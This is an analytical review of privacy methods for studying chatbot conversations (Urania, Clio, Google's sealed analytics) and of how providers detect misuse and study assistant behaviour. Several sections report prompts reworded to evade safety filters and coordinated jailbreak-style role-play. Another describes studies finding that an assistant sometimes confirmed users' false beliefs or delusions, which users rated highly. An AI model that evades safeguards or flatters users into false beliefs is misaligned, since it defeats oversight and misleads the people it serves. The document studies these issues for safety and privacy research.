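Every method except the public one uses a filter called partition selection, which adds noise to the number of conversations containing a word and keeps the word only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold. For example, if each conversation supplies up to five words, with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 55. A word such as "Parkinson's" then has at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of being kept if it appears in only one conversation, and needs to appear in about 55 to have an even chance.

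These numbers count conversations because Urania protects each conversation rather than each user. Knop and Liu write that the noise ensures "only keywords common to multiple users are selected", but this is true only if nobody contributes many conversations. One person who mentioned the same rare word in 60 conversations could get it onto the list even if nobody else used it. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

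### How much detail survived

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations. Clio's code is not public, so they compared Urania with Simple-Clio, a simplified version of Clio that clusters without noise and writes its descriptions directly from summaries. The table shows the results with keywords chosen by word frequency. The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

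| Setting, as the paper labels it | Total epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Simple-Clio's topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 times | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 150 times | 8% |

Without noise, Urania found 91% of the topics, so writing from keywords instead of summaries loses fairly little, and the noise causes most of the loss. The private clustering method was a main cause, producing about 3,700 usable clusters at the weakest privacy setting and only about 300 at the strongest. Even the strongest setting allows the odds to change by a factor of 150, so Urania lost nearly all the topics before the formal guarantee became strong.

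Liu and colleagues also report that a language model comparing the two systems' descriptions of the same conversation preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time. But when a model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so both sets of descriptions were poor. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, for example, Simple-Clio's title was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more sensitive to this loss of detail.

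Urania's descriptions also stayed close in meaning to Simple-Clio's at every setting, with an average similarity of about 0.75. This measure compares each Urania description with the nearest one from Simple-Clio, so topics that Urania missed don't lower the score. The score was highest at the strongest setting, where Urania had lost 92% of the topics.

### Testing for leaks

To test privacy directly, Liu and colleagues made 99 artificial conversations on everyday subjects and one on a sensitive medical subject. They ran each system 200 times, including the medical conversation in half of the runs, and tried to tell from the output which runs had included it. They measured the chance that a run with the medical conversation would look more likely to contain it than a run without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Urania scored 0.53 at an epsilon of 21, and Simple-Clio scored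 0.58.

Knop and Liu describe this as evidence of "significantly stronger protection", which overstates the result. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.05. The test was also much weaker than the planted-conversation attack on Clio.

Annamalai and colleagues tried that stronger attack on a worst-case version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of possible diseases. When the attacker named a disease, it was correct 15–51% of the time at an epsilon of 25, depending on the models, and 58–100% of the time at an epsilon of 50. On their copy of Clio, it was always correct. The formal guarantee is practically meaningless at epsilons this large, but the noise still made the attacker's answers less reliable because it could cause a description to name a disease that nobody in the cluster had.

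### Urania on real conversations

Google engineer Pravilov (2026) gave a talk in June 2026 titled *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*. According to its abstract, the talk covers the practical uses and operational challenges of Urania in real-world settings, but the abstract doesn't name a product.

Clearer evidence came in November from *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…?* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). The study used Urania to analyze 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people around the world made or edited images with Google's Gemini chatbot. The roughly 800 published clusters have titles such as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing" and "Physics Diagrams and Scientific Problem Visualization".

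All the statistics together have an epsilon of at most 0.04 and a delta of zero. A neighbour who was 50% sure of a guess about one conversation could therefore become at most 51% sure. The guarantee again applies to single conversations, but even someone with 25 conversations has a combined epsilon of at most 1.

This guarantee is far stronger than any in the original Urania tests. Larger clusters are probably part of the explanation, since they could average as many as 2,500 conversations, compared with about 150 in Simple-Clio. Random sampling also strengthens the guarantee. If an analysis includes each conversation with a probability of 1%, an epsilon of 1 for the sampled data becomes about 0.017 for any particular conversation, because that conversation is probably not in the sample.

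Tucker-Ray and colleagues say the noise makes precise comparisons of prompt length and vocabulary impossible. Some of their other figures look more exact than they are. In their ranking of countries by how often people asked to change an image's lighting, Somalia came first at 28.4% and Malaysia second at 28.3%. A country needed only slightly more than 100 such requests to qualify, so either percentage could be based on about 350 conversations. With so few, sampling error would be about five percentage points either way, before any privacy noise.

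### Sealing the analysis itself

Differential privacy limits what published results reveal, but it doesn't stop the people running the analysis from reading the conversations. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory, can prevent this because the computer's operator cannot read the data inside. It can also prove to outsiders which program it is running.

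*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining such environments with open-source code. Earlier systems for studying data from people's devices either had to add too much noise to each device's contribution or relied on the provider to apply the noise honestly. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) announced a version that uses language models. Google calls this version provably private insights.

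Google uses it in Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. The developers wanted to know whether people were recording business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves. The system answers this without showing Google any transcripts:

1. The phone of someone who has agreed to help improve the app encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy stating which programs may process it.
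2. A key service, which itself runs in a sealed environment, releases the decryption key only to those programs.
3. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, labels the transcript with a topic inside another sealed environment, then resets before it receives the next one.
4. A program adds up the labels and adds noise, with an epsilon of 1 in the example Google published.
5. Google receives the noisy totals.

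Developers can change the question they ask the model without weakening the guarantee, because the final program limits each upload's effect on the totals whatever the label is. Even a question designed to single out one person would produce only a noisy count.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the privacy guarantee as user-level. According to the technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, by Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), it applies to a single upload from a device. The two guarantees are equivalent only if each person uploads once. A team that wants to protect everything a person does in a week must therefore schedule only one upload per person that week. Google planned to let the server group uploads by person instead.

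### What outsiders can check

Google publishes the code for the key service and the programs that process the data, and anyone can rebuild the programs to confirm that they match the published code. A public log lists the approved versions and policies, including the epsilon and delta. Before uploading, the phone checks that the key service and the policy are in the log. An outsider can therefore detect, without Google's cooperation, an approved program that would release raw transcripts or leave out the noise.

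Some things still have to be taken on trust:

- **The hardware.** The system assumes that the chip maker (AMD, in Recorder's case) does not collude with Google. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current sealed environments have known weaknesses.
- **Indirect leaks.** The length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes or its pattern of memory use might reveal something about the contents. Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet prevent this.
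- **Deletion.** The keys have expiry dates, but outsiders cannot verify that Google enforces them on time.
- **The phone.** The guarantees concern processing on the server, so users also rely on the phone's software to encrypt the right data and carry out the checks.

None of this shows that the labels are correct. If Gemma confuses lectures with business meetings, the totals will be wrong, and Google's staff cannot open the transcripts to check. Google suggests having a second model inside the sealed environment grade the first, but that model can make mistakes too.

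Recorder's transcripts are on people's phones, so analysing them in a sealed environment keeps Google from ever reading them. A chatbot provider, by contrast, usually has the conversations on its own servers already. Sealing the analysis would show that the study itself exposed nothing, but the provider would still have the originals.

### What the guarantee costs

Noise hides small groups by design, including some worth knowing about, such as people with a rare medical problem or a few accounts misusing a model. Liu and colleagues also suspect that private clustering drops some kinds of conversation more than others, though their tests could not show which.

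Each analysis of the same data also uses up part of a privacy budget, because the epsilons add up. Twelve questions with an epsilon of 1 each have a total of 12, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 160,000. To keep the total at 1, the analyst would have to make the noise in every answer twelve times as large. If the unit of protection is a conversation, each new month of conversations gets a new budget, but someone who uses the chatbot every month is exposed again each time.

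In Google's system, the key service records how often each upload has contributed to a result and enforces a limit. It stores this record with the decryption keys, so an operator who restarted the service to erase the record would also destroy access to the data.

A strict privacy budget makes it harder to ask good questions. Anthropic's teams usually revise their questions, and each revision would use up more of the budget. Practising on public conversations is only a partial substitute.

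The limit on each person's contribution is hard to choose for a similar reason, because analysts can't look at the data to see what is typical. Cheu and colleagues automated the choice with a system that sets aside a random portion of the uploads and privately estimates a limit that about 83% of them would not exceed. The system then counts only the remaining uploads, so that no upload incurs privacy loss from both steps.

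The engineering is also demanding. Razeghi had to build a version of Urania from the published description because no public one existed. In 2025, Google's sealed system ran a small model on ordinary processors, and Cheu and colleagues listed larger models and private clustering as future work. The abstract of Tandon's June 2026 talk, *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*, still gives Recorder as the system's real-world application. Recorder's data is processed inside the sealed system, but the analysis produces only counts of labels. Urania produces written descriptions but relies on Google to handle the conversations properly.

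### Formal guarantees or tested safeguards

Anthropic decided against differential privacy because Clio "produces rich textual descriptions". Google's researchers answer that text can have a differential privacy guarantee if a model writes it only from differentially private keywords. They also object that Clio's safeguards depend on how particular models respond to particular prompts. A new model could therefore weaken the safeguards without anyone noticing, and Anthropic would have to keep testing them.

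Urania shows that private descriptions are possible, as Google argued, but its results also support Anthropic's point about richness, because a description built from a few common keywords cannot contain the unexpected detail that makes clusters useful for discovering new uses. The case for differential privacy is much stronger for percentages. A count of how many messages fall under a fixed label needs little noise when the groups are large, and the analyst loses no text.

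A provider could use both methods, publishing counts with mathematical privacy guarantees and keeping detailed clusters for a few authorized staff. Anthropic, however, made the detailed text of its pilot's clusters public, without a formal limit on what an attacker could learn from it.

Google does not use differential privacy for all its own research. Its ATLAS project, a 2026 study of 15 million interactions with language models, relies instead on removing personal details and summarizing what remains. Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom works at Google, expect that approach to be vulnerable to attacks like theirs, but they have not tested this.

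## Finding misuse in aggregate data

The methods described so far keep analysts from learning who said what. But to stop fraud, a provider has to identify the accounts responsible before it can ban them. Anthropic therefore also runs Clio as a safety tool, with several of its privacy protections switched off.

### Abuse that shows only across accounts

A request for thirty search keywords for an online mattress shop is ordinary, and a classifier that judges one conversation at a time should let it pass. But if 400 new accounts ask a chatbot for keywords about the same mattresses in the same week, one operator is probably running them all.

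Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which Clio produced a large cluster of conversations where many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the spammers had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's normal filters.

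In a second case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids such content but doesn't usually remove an account for one violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. In the third case, several accounts generated heavy traffic, and their owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

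Clustering by meaning helps here because a search for repeated text fails once the operator rewords each copy. Tamkin and colleagues say several of these attempts would have escaped such a search. They don't say how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so the cases show the method can work but not how reliable it is.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes larger, more recent networks. It accuses three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's replies, which they collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, a request any business user might make. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic says it detects such patterns with classifiers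 and "behavioral fingerprinting" and does not mention Clio.

Deception can be just as hard to detect from a chat alone. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a Chinese app studio had used Claude that April to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. The apps advertised that all matches were human, and at least 25,000 users talked to the invented people over two weeks. Claude's instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and the false advertising and the charges for continuing to chat didn't appear in any exchange.

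### Elections and new capabilities

Anthropic also uses Clio when its staff don't know what kind of misuse to expect. When they screened political conversations before the 2024 US elections, many of the resulting clusters covered harmless uses, such as explaining the political system and helping with academic data analysis. Other clusters led to further Clio runs, limited reading of conversations and, in some cases, bans.

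Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. The search for unforeseen harms therefore mainly found misuse that Anthropic had anticipated. This is mildly reassuring, though a sophisticated disinformation campaign would have tried harder to look like ordinary use.

The review of computer-use sessions after the October 2024 launch was also done with Clio. Tamkin and colleagues say staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against accounts, but they give no examples of the misuse.

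### What changes in a safety run

| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Hides clusters with too few accounts or conversations | Yes | No |
| Drops descriptions that a model judges too revealing | Yes | No |
| Lets staff trace results to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Researchers, and sometimes the public | A small number of authorized staff |
| Whether anyone reads conversations | No | Designated staff may read those flagged for breaking the rules |

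Each privacy protection would defeat the purpose of a search for misuse. A minimum cluster size would hide one person operating four accounts. The automated audit would drop a cluster that named the company a fraudster was impersonating. If staff could not trace a cluster to specific accounts, they could not ban anyone based on it.

The privacy results for Clio's published research, including the Imperial College audit, don't apply to enforcement. In safety runs, which can also include some API traffic, users' privacy depends mainly on limits on who may see the data.

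Anthropic has good reasons to accept this. Coordinated abuse often hurts people who never agreed to anything, such as dating-app customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, run through ChatGPT accounts and the API, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Clusters let investigators notice that several hundred accounts are behaving alike and read only that group's conversations, instead of having to read far more to find the pattern. Anthropic also said in 2024 that it took no automated action based on a cluster alone, which gives a person the chance to notice a mistake.

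The September 2026 report also argues that biology research that could produce either a medicine or a weapon may look the same in a chat whichever one the user wants to make, so a classifier cannot reliably tell what the user intends. Anthropic concludes that it needs to know who the user is and where they work, and to keep enough data to notice misuse later.

### The civil-liberties objection

The technique could be used to find people other than spammers. The election search included conversations with even a loose link to American politics. If staff had searched instead for conversations about attending protests or obtaining an abortion, the same steps would have produced clusters of people discussing those topics and a way to trace their accounts.

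Tamkin and colleagues recognize that a tool like Clio could threaten civil liberties. They respond with strict access controls, short retention periods and limits on data collection to what the task needs. They also consulted civil-society experts, including about government access to data. But these safeguards are internal company rules, which users cannot inspect and future management could relax.

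Governments can compel a provider to hand over information. US agencies can demand the content of conversations under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and can use national security letters to request limited information about a user's identity. Anthropic reports receiving between 0 and 99 such letters, orders and directives in 2024, targeting between 0 and 99 accounts. Any such demand would be easier to meet if a search had already sorted conversations by subject and linked them to accounts.

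Providers also share information voluntarily. For its September report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It argues that early knowledge of such work can inform policy and, in extreme cases, support law enforcement. Many of these users were probably evading Anthropic's regional restrictions, but Anthropic searched for them by employer, which is closer to intelligence gathering than to enforcing its terms of service.

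Some of the people whose chats were uncovered had not chosen to use Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as Kimi's. While investigating Moonshot, Anthropic learned that one of these customers, an engineer who could not have known that Anthropic was involved, had revealed several companies' internal code and working passwords.

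Mistaken bans are a more everyday harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025 and 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 (about 3%) succeeded. That is roughly one successful appeal for every 850 bans. Neither ratio measures how often bans are mistaken, because operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal and some innocent users will give up. The figures also cover all enforcement, of which Clio is a small part.

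The case for tracing accounts is strongest when a search starts from signs of coordination and there are victims to protect, and much weaker when it starts from a political subject or an employer. An outside audit of the questions staff ask in safety runs would answer part of the objection, and it wouldn't require publishing anything that helps fraudsters.

### Checking the safety classifiers

Anthropic's automated classifiers flag harmful conversations one at a time and make mistakes. Clio can show where the mistakes are concentrated, so staff can look for errors by cluster before reading any chats.

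Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). For each cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged.

Across clusters, the correlation between concern score and flag rate was 0.71, where 1 would mean a perfect rising linear relationship and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so differences in concern score account for about half of the variation in flag rates. The remaining variation is the useful part, because a cluster with many flags but low concern suggests false alarms, and one with high concern but few flags suggests misses.

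| Cluster or type of conversation | Apparent error | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| CVs and job applications | False alarm | Personal details may have looked like an attempt to track someone |
| Programming questions touching on security or networks | False alarm | The classifier flagged several such clusters as harmful |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | False alarm | The text lists weapons, attacks and damage |
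| Choosing profile pictures | False alarm | An innocuous cluster with a high flag rate |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Miss | The classifiers often let these through, although the rules forbid them |
| An "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence | Partial miss | Flagged in 60% of conversations |
| "Unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes | Partial miss | Flagged in 31% of conversations |

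Some conversations in the cluster may have been mild, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that the classifiers missed the other 40%. When they did miss one, the user may still not have gotten what they wanted, because Claude may have refused, and Anthropic runs other classifiers that this comparison left out.

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern scores as ground truth for this exercise, which gives the scores too much credit. The scoring prompt lists "potential self-harm" as an example of a 4. A conversation with someone in distress may therefore score highly even if the person broke no rule, and a cluster of such conversations would look like a failure of the classifiers. A kind of harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss is harder to notice, because its cluster has a low score and a low flag rate.

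Averages also hide isolated cases. If two conversations in a cluster of 200 are rated 5 and the other 198 are rated 1, the cluster averages 1.04. The published chart omits clusters that average below 1.75, so this one would not appear.

### Too rare to form a cluster

The expected number of cases in a random sample is the sample size multiplied by how common the behaviour is. For something that happens once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000, the size of each outside study in 2026, gives

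$$\lambda = 250{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 2.5$$

where $\lambda$ is the expected number of cases. If they occur independently, the chance of finding none is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%, and the chance of finding ten or more is about 1 in 3,600. Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum cluster size, but two or three conversations are far too few for any sensible one. With a minimum of 50, an analyst would need five million conversations to expect 50 cases, and even then would have only about an even chance of reaching the minimum.

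Switching off the minimum doesn't solve this, because three unusual requests would usually still be grouped into a larger cluster about something else, which investigators would have no reason to open.

Screening can help if staff know what they are looking for. Ten million conversations would contain about 100 cases of our rare behaviour. Suppose a model selects 90 of them, along with one in every 1,000 of the other conversations. The behaviour would then make up 0.9% of about 10,090 selected conversations, compared with 0.001% of the original ten million. Ninety similar requests in a set that small could well form their own cluster.

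The screening would cost roughly $3,000 at the 2024 prices in Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate, so money is hardly an obstacle. The drawbacks are that a model has to examine ten million conversations to find 90, and that people can screen only for dangers they have already thought of.

A classifier that checks every request is more likely than aggregate analysis to catch a single serious case. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research intended to make a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and hid its traffic behind a service with zero data retention. They had no such request to start from in the spam case, where the network was the only sign that anything was wrong.

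### Where the misuse reports get their findings

OpenAI and Anthropic have published many accounts of misuse since 2025, but few of the findings come from aggregate analysis. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) is the clearest example of Clio being used to investigate misuse. Its main case is a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political social media accounts and to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. Anthropic says its investigators used Clio, classifiers and hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes conversations and then summarizes the summaries. It doesn't say which method exposed which case.

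In August of that year, Anthropic (2025) attributed a further set of cases to a dedicated team that investigates individual operations in depth. The September 2026 report also presents investigations of this kind, apart from the 30-day search. Leads can also come from outside the provider. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partner organizations and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff.

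Even in the distillation cases, which began with patterns across thousands of accounts, Anthropic ended up identifying individuals. It used internet addresses and other details of the requests to attribute the campaigns, and traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

OpenAI's reports are also based on account investigations. Its February 2026 report reproduces a scam centre's list of victims, with an estimate of how much money to take from each and the names blacked out. It also mentions users who gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Details like these come from reading what people typed, and those messages are also the main evidence for the scam's size. OpenAI warns that it cannot verify the scammers' claims about their victims and earnings.

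The word "cluster" has more than one meaning in these reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) uses it for a set of accounts that investigators believe belong together, whereas the people behind a Clio cluster may have no connection to each other. The June report covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) started from AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert community in Israel. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a fake think tank.

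*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) combines the two approaches. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study summarized each account's behaviour and matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which yielded 13,873 observations. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

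These percentages cover only attackers Anthropic caught and could document in enough detail, so they don't measure how common cyber misuse is among Claude's users. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, although they also found more accounts asking for help inside networks the attackers had already broken into.

The case reports are no better a guide to how common misuse is, because providers choose cases for their novelty. But they show what determined people attempt in far more detail than a cluster title could.

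### Misuse in the outside studies

Research runs also turn up misuse. When Stanford, Oxford and METR studied Claude conversations in 2026, some of their clusters described people seeking help with prohibited activities. Anthropic shared most of these clusters with the researchers because it believed the public should know how people misuse its product. It withheld descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards, since publishing them could help others do the same.

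| Study | Open-ended clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the question that Anthropic withdrew because of its wording. The affected clusters in the Stanford study were more than twice the average size, so Anthropic was not just removing rare topics. But a cluster's title can be more alarming than most of its contents, so we cannot conclude that 4% of conversations involved someone evading a safeguard.

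Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and briefly explained each change. It reviewed the material itself, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision. Outsiders can therefore use the published data to study what people try to do with Claude, but not how its safeguards fail, where independent evidence would be especially valuable.

Anthropic's enforcement staff routinely receive the clusters that reveal violations. They get only aggregated results, which don't identify anyone, but this arrangement wouldn't stop them from starting a safety run on the same subject that links results to accounts.

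## Studying how assistants behave and how people respond

Conversation records contain both sides, so researchers can study the assistant with the same methods they use to study users. They can have a language model read every conversation and record whether the assistant disagreed, which values it appealed to, or whether the user seemed distressed. These questions take judgement, so the results can depend on who or what answered them and by what standard.

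Four large-scale studies have examined how assistants behave and how people respond. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) catalogued the values that Claude expresses. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, looked for emotional attachment to the chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude might distort what people believe, value or do.

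| Study | Conversations | Who judged them | What the rates count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 308,210 from Claude.ai, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversations |
| Phang and colleagues | Over 3 million from ChatGPT's voice mode | A language model asking 25 set questions | Conversations, and each user's share of them |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT traffic, amount not stated | Automated detection, using guides that clinicians reviewed | Messages, and users active in a week |
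| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million from Claude.ai, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, after a cheaper model's screening | Conversations |

### The values Claude expresses

Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations and kept the 44% in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. They defined a value as any normative consideration that guides how the model chooses a response. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, that suggestion expresses the value "personal agency".

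They found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Others were tied to particular subjects, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. A few conversations showed values like "dominance" and "amorality", which led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training).

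These percentages partly reflect the judge's choice of words, since Claude was presumably trying to help in far more than 23.4% of conversations. The judge also applied different rules to Claude and to users. It could infer Claude's values from its choices but, for privacy, recorded a user's values only when the user stated them. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the 1.4% of conversations where it found no values for Claude and the 54.9% where it found none for the user.

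Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. These are shares of the whole sample, since the response categories add up to only 64.3%, though the paper seems to present them as shares of the conversations in which users expressed values. Among only those conversations, Claude supported the user's values in about 66% and resisted them in about 8%.

The 64.3% is also hard to reconcile with the other result, that only 45.1% of conversations contained user values. In at least 19% of the sample, Claude was labeled as reacting to user values that were not identified using the other prompt. This is probably because the labels for Claude's reactions also covered values the user only implied.

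Human reviewers considered the extracted values an accurate representation of the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the values the judge listed were accurate, but weaker evidence that it didn't overlook any.

### When Claude takes over a decision

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" if their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment.

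The judge rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. In one cluster about distorted actions, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them, then came back for the next one.

Of the three types of severe potential, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

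The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, users had done something they seemed to regret, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and later telling it "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound because most people who regret something won't return to tell Claude, but this holds only if the judge raised few false alarms.

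The researchers wanted to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, and clustering helped them identify one kind of false alarm. In the second most common pattern among the 539 flagged conversations they examined, users reversed the roles and made Claude call them "Master".

Users often liked the conversations that worried the researchers. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, while those in which users regretted an action were rated much lower. This matters because companies use such ratings in training. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer.

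Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise may reflect a change in Claude, in who submits ratings, or both. If better models give users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, personal conversations will make up more of the feedback even without becoming more common overall.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

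Phang and colleagues used five broad classifiers to look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. Twenty narrower classifiers followed up on any conversation that a related broad one had flagged. Some of these checked for user behavior, such as expressing affection, and others for assistant behavior, such as using pet names like "honey".

The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the feature on at least one day. The software stored only labels but linked them to internal account identifiers so the researchers could follow each person over time.

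Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, a few people triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all conversations would hide this small group. MIT Media Lab describes the analysis as covering nearly 40 million interactions, but the paper reports roughly 36 million classifications of just over three million conversations, so the Lab's figure probably counts classifications.

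Platform data alone could not show whether ChatGPT's behaviour affected how people used it, so the researchers also ran a 28-day randomized trial. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and received personal conversation prompts, practical ones or none.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end but socialized less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so these changes can't be attributed to it. People who used it for longer were lonelier, but they chose how long to use it, and loneliness may have led them to use it more. The comparison between voice and text is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. Voice users reported less loneliness and dependence, but only when the analysis adjusted for time spent using ChatGPT. Voice may have affected how long people used it,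 so the adjustment loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

Anthropic used Clio for its own study of emotional use in 2025. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations. Anthropic left out fiction writing and analysed role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. OpenAI's study had different rules and concentrated on heavy voice users, so comparing the two studies cannot show which chatbot attracts more emotional use.

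### The same crisis counted by message and by person

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 show how much the unit matters.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

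If users with signs of psychosis or mania send an average number of messages, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs, and the rest might be about recipes or homework. The percentage of messages therefore makes the problem look smaller than the percentage of people does. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. The two figures for suicide can't be compared this way because they count different signs.

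Both measures can miss danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI has since acknowledged that warning signs may be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A classifier given one message at a time, with little context, might not flag any of them.

OpenAI also measured its model's responses and reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable ones in these three areas by 65–80% in recent traffic. It graded the responses against written guides that describe good and bad responses. OpenAI also uses these guides to train the model, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to meet the grading criteria. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones. Their finding independently supports a real improvement, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so the two sets of figures measure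 different changes.

### How the 2026 pilot worked

In all four studies, the company that made the chatbot took part in the research. The pilot that Anthropic ran in 2026 let outsiders choose the questions. The participants were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. Anthropic picked groups that it already knew and trusted to cope with a new process. Each study went through the same steps:

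1. From February, Anthropic explained what Clio could do, and each group proposed its research questions and the exact facets it wanted.
2. Anthropic's staff helped to put the questions into a form that Clio could answer.
3. Clio ran the questions on WildChat, and the group had a final chance to revise them.
4. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
5. Clio answered the questions for a new random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May.
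6. Anthropic's staff read every cluster and withheld a few that could help people evade its safeguards.
7. The group had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first draft.

Anthropic could object to a draft on only a few grounds, including accuracy, and it asked for some corrections to how the groups described Clio's method. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

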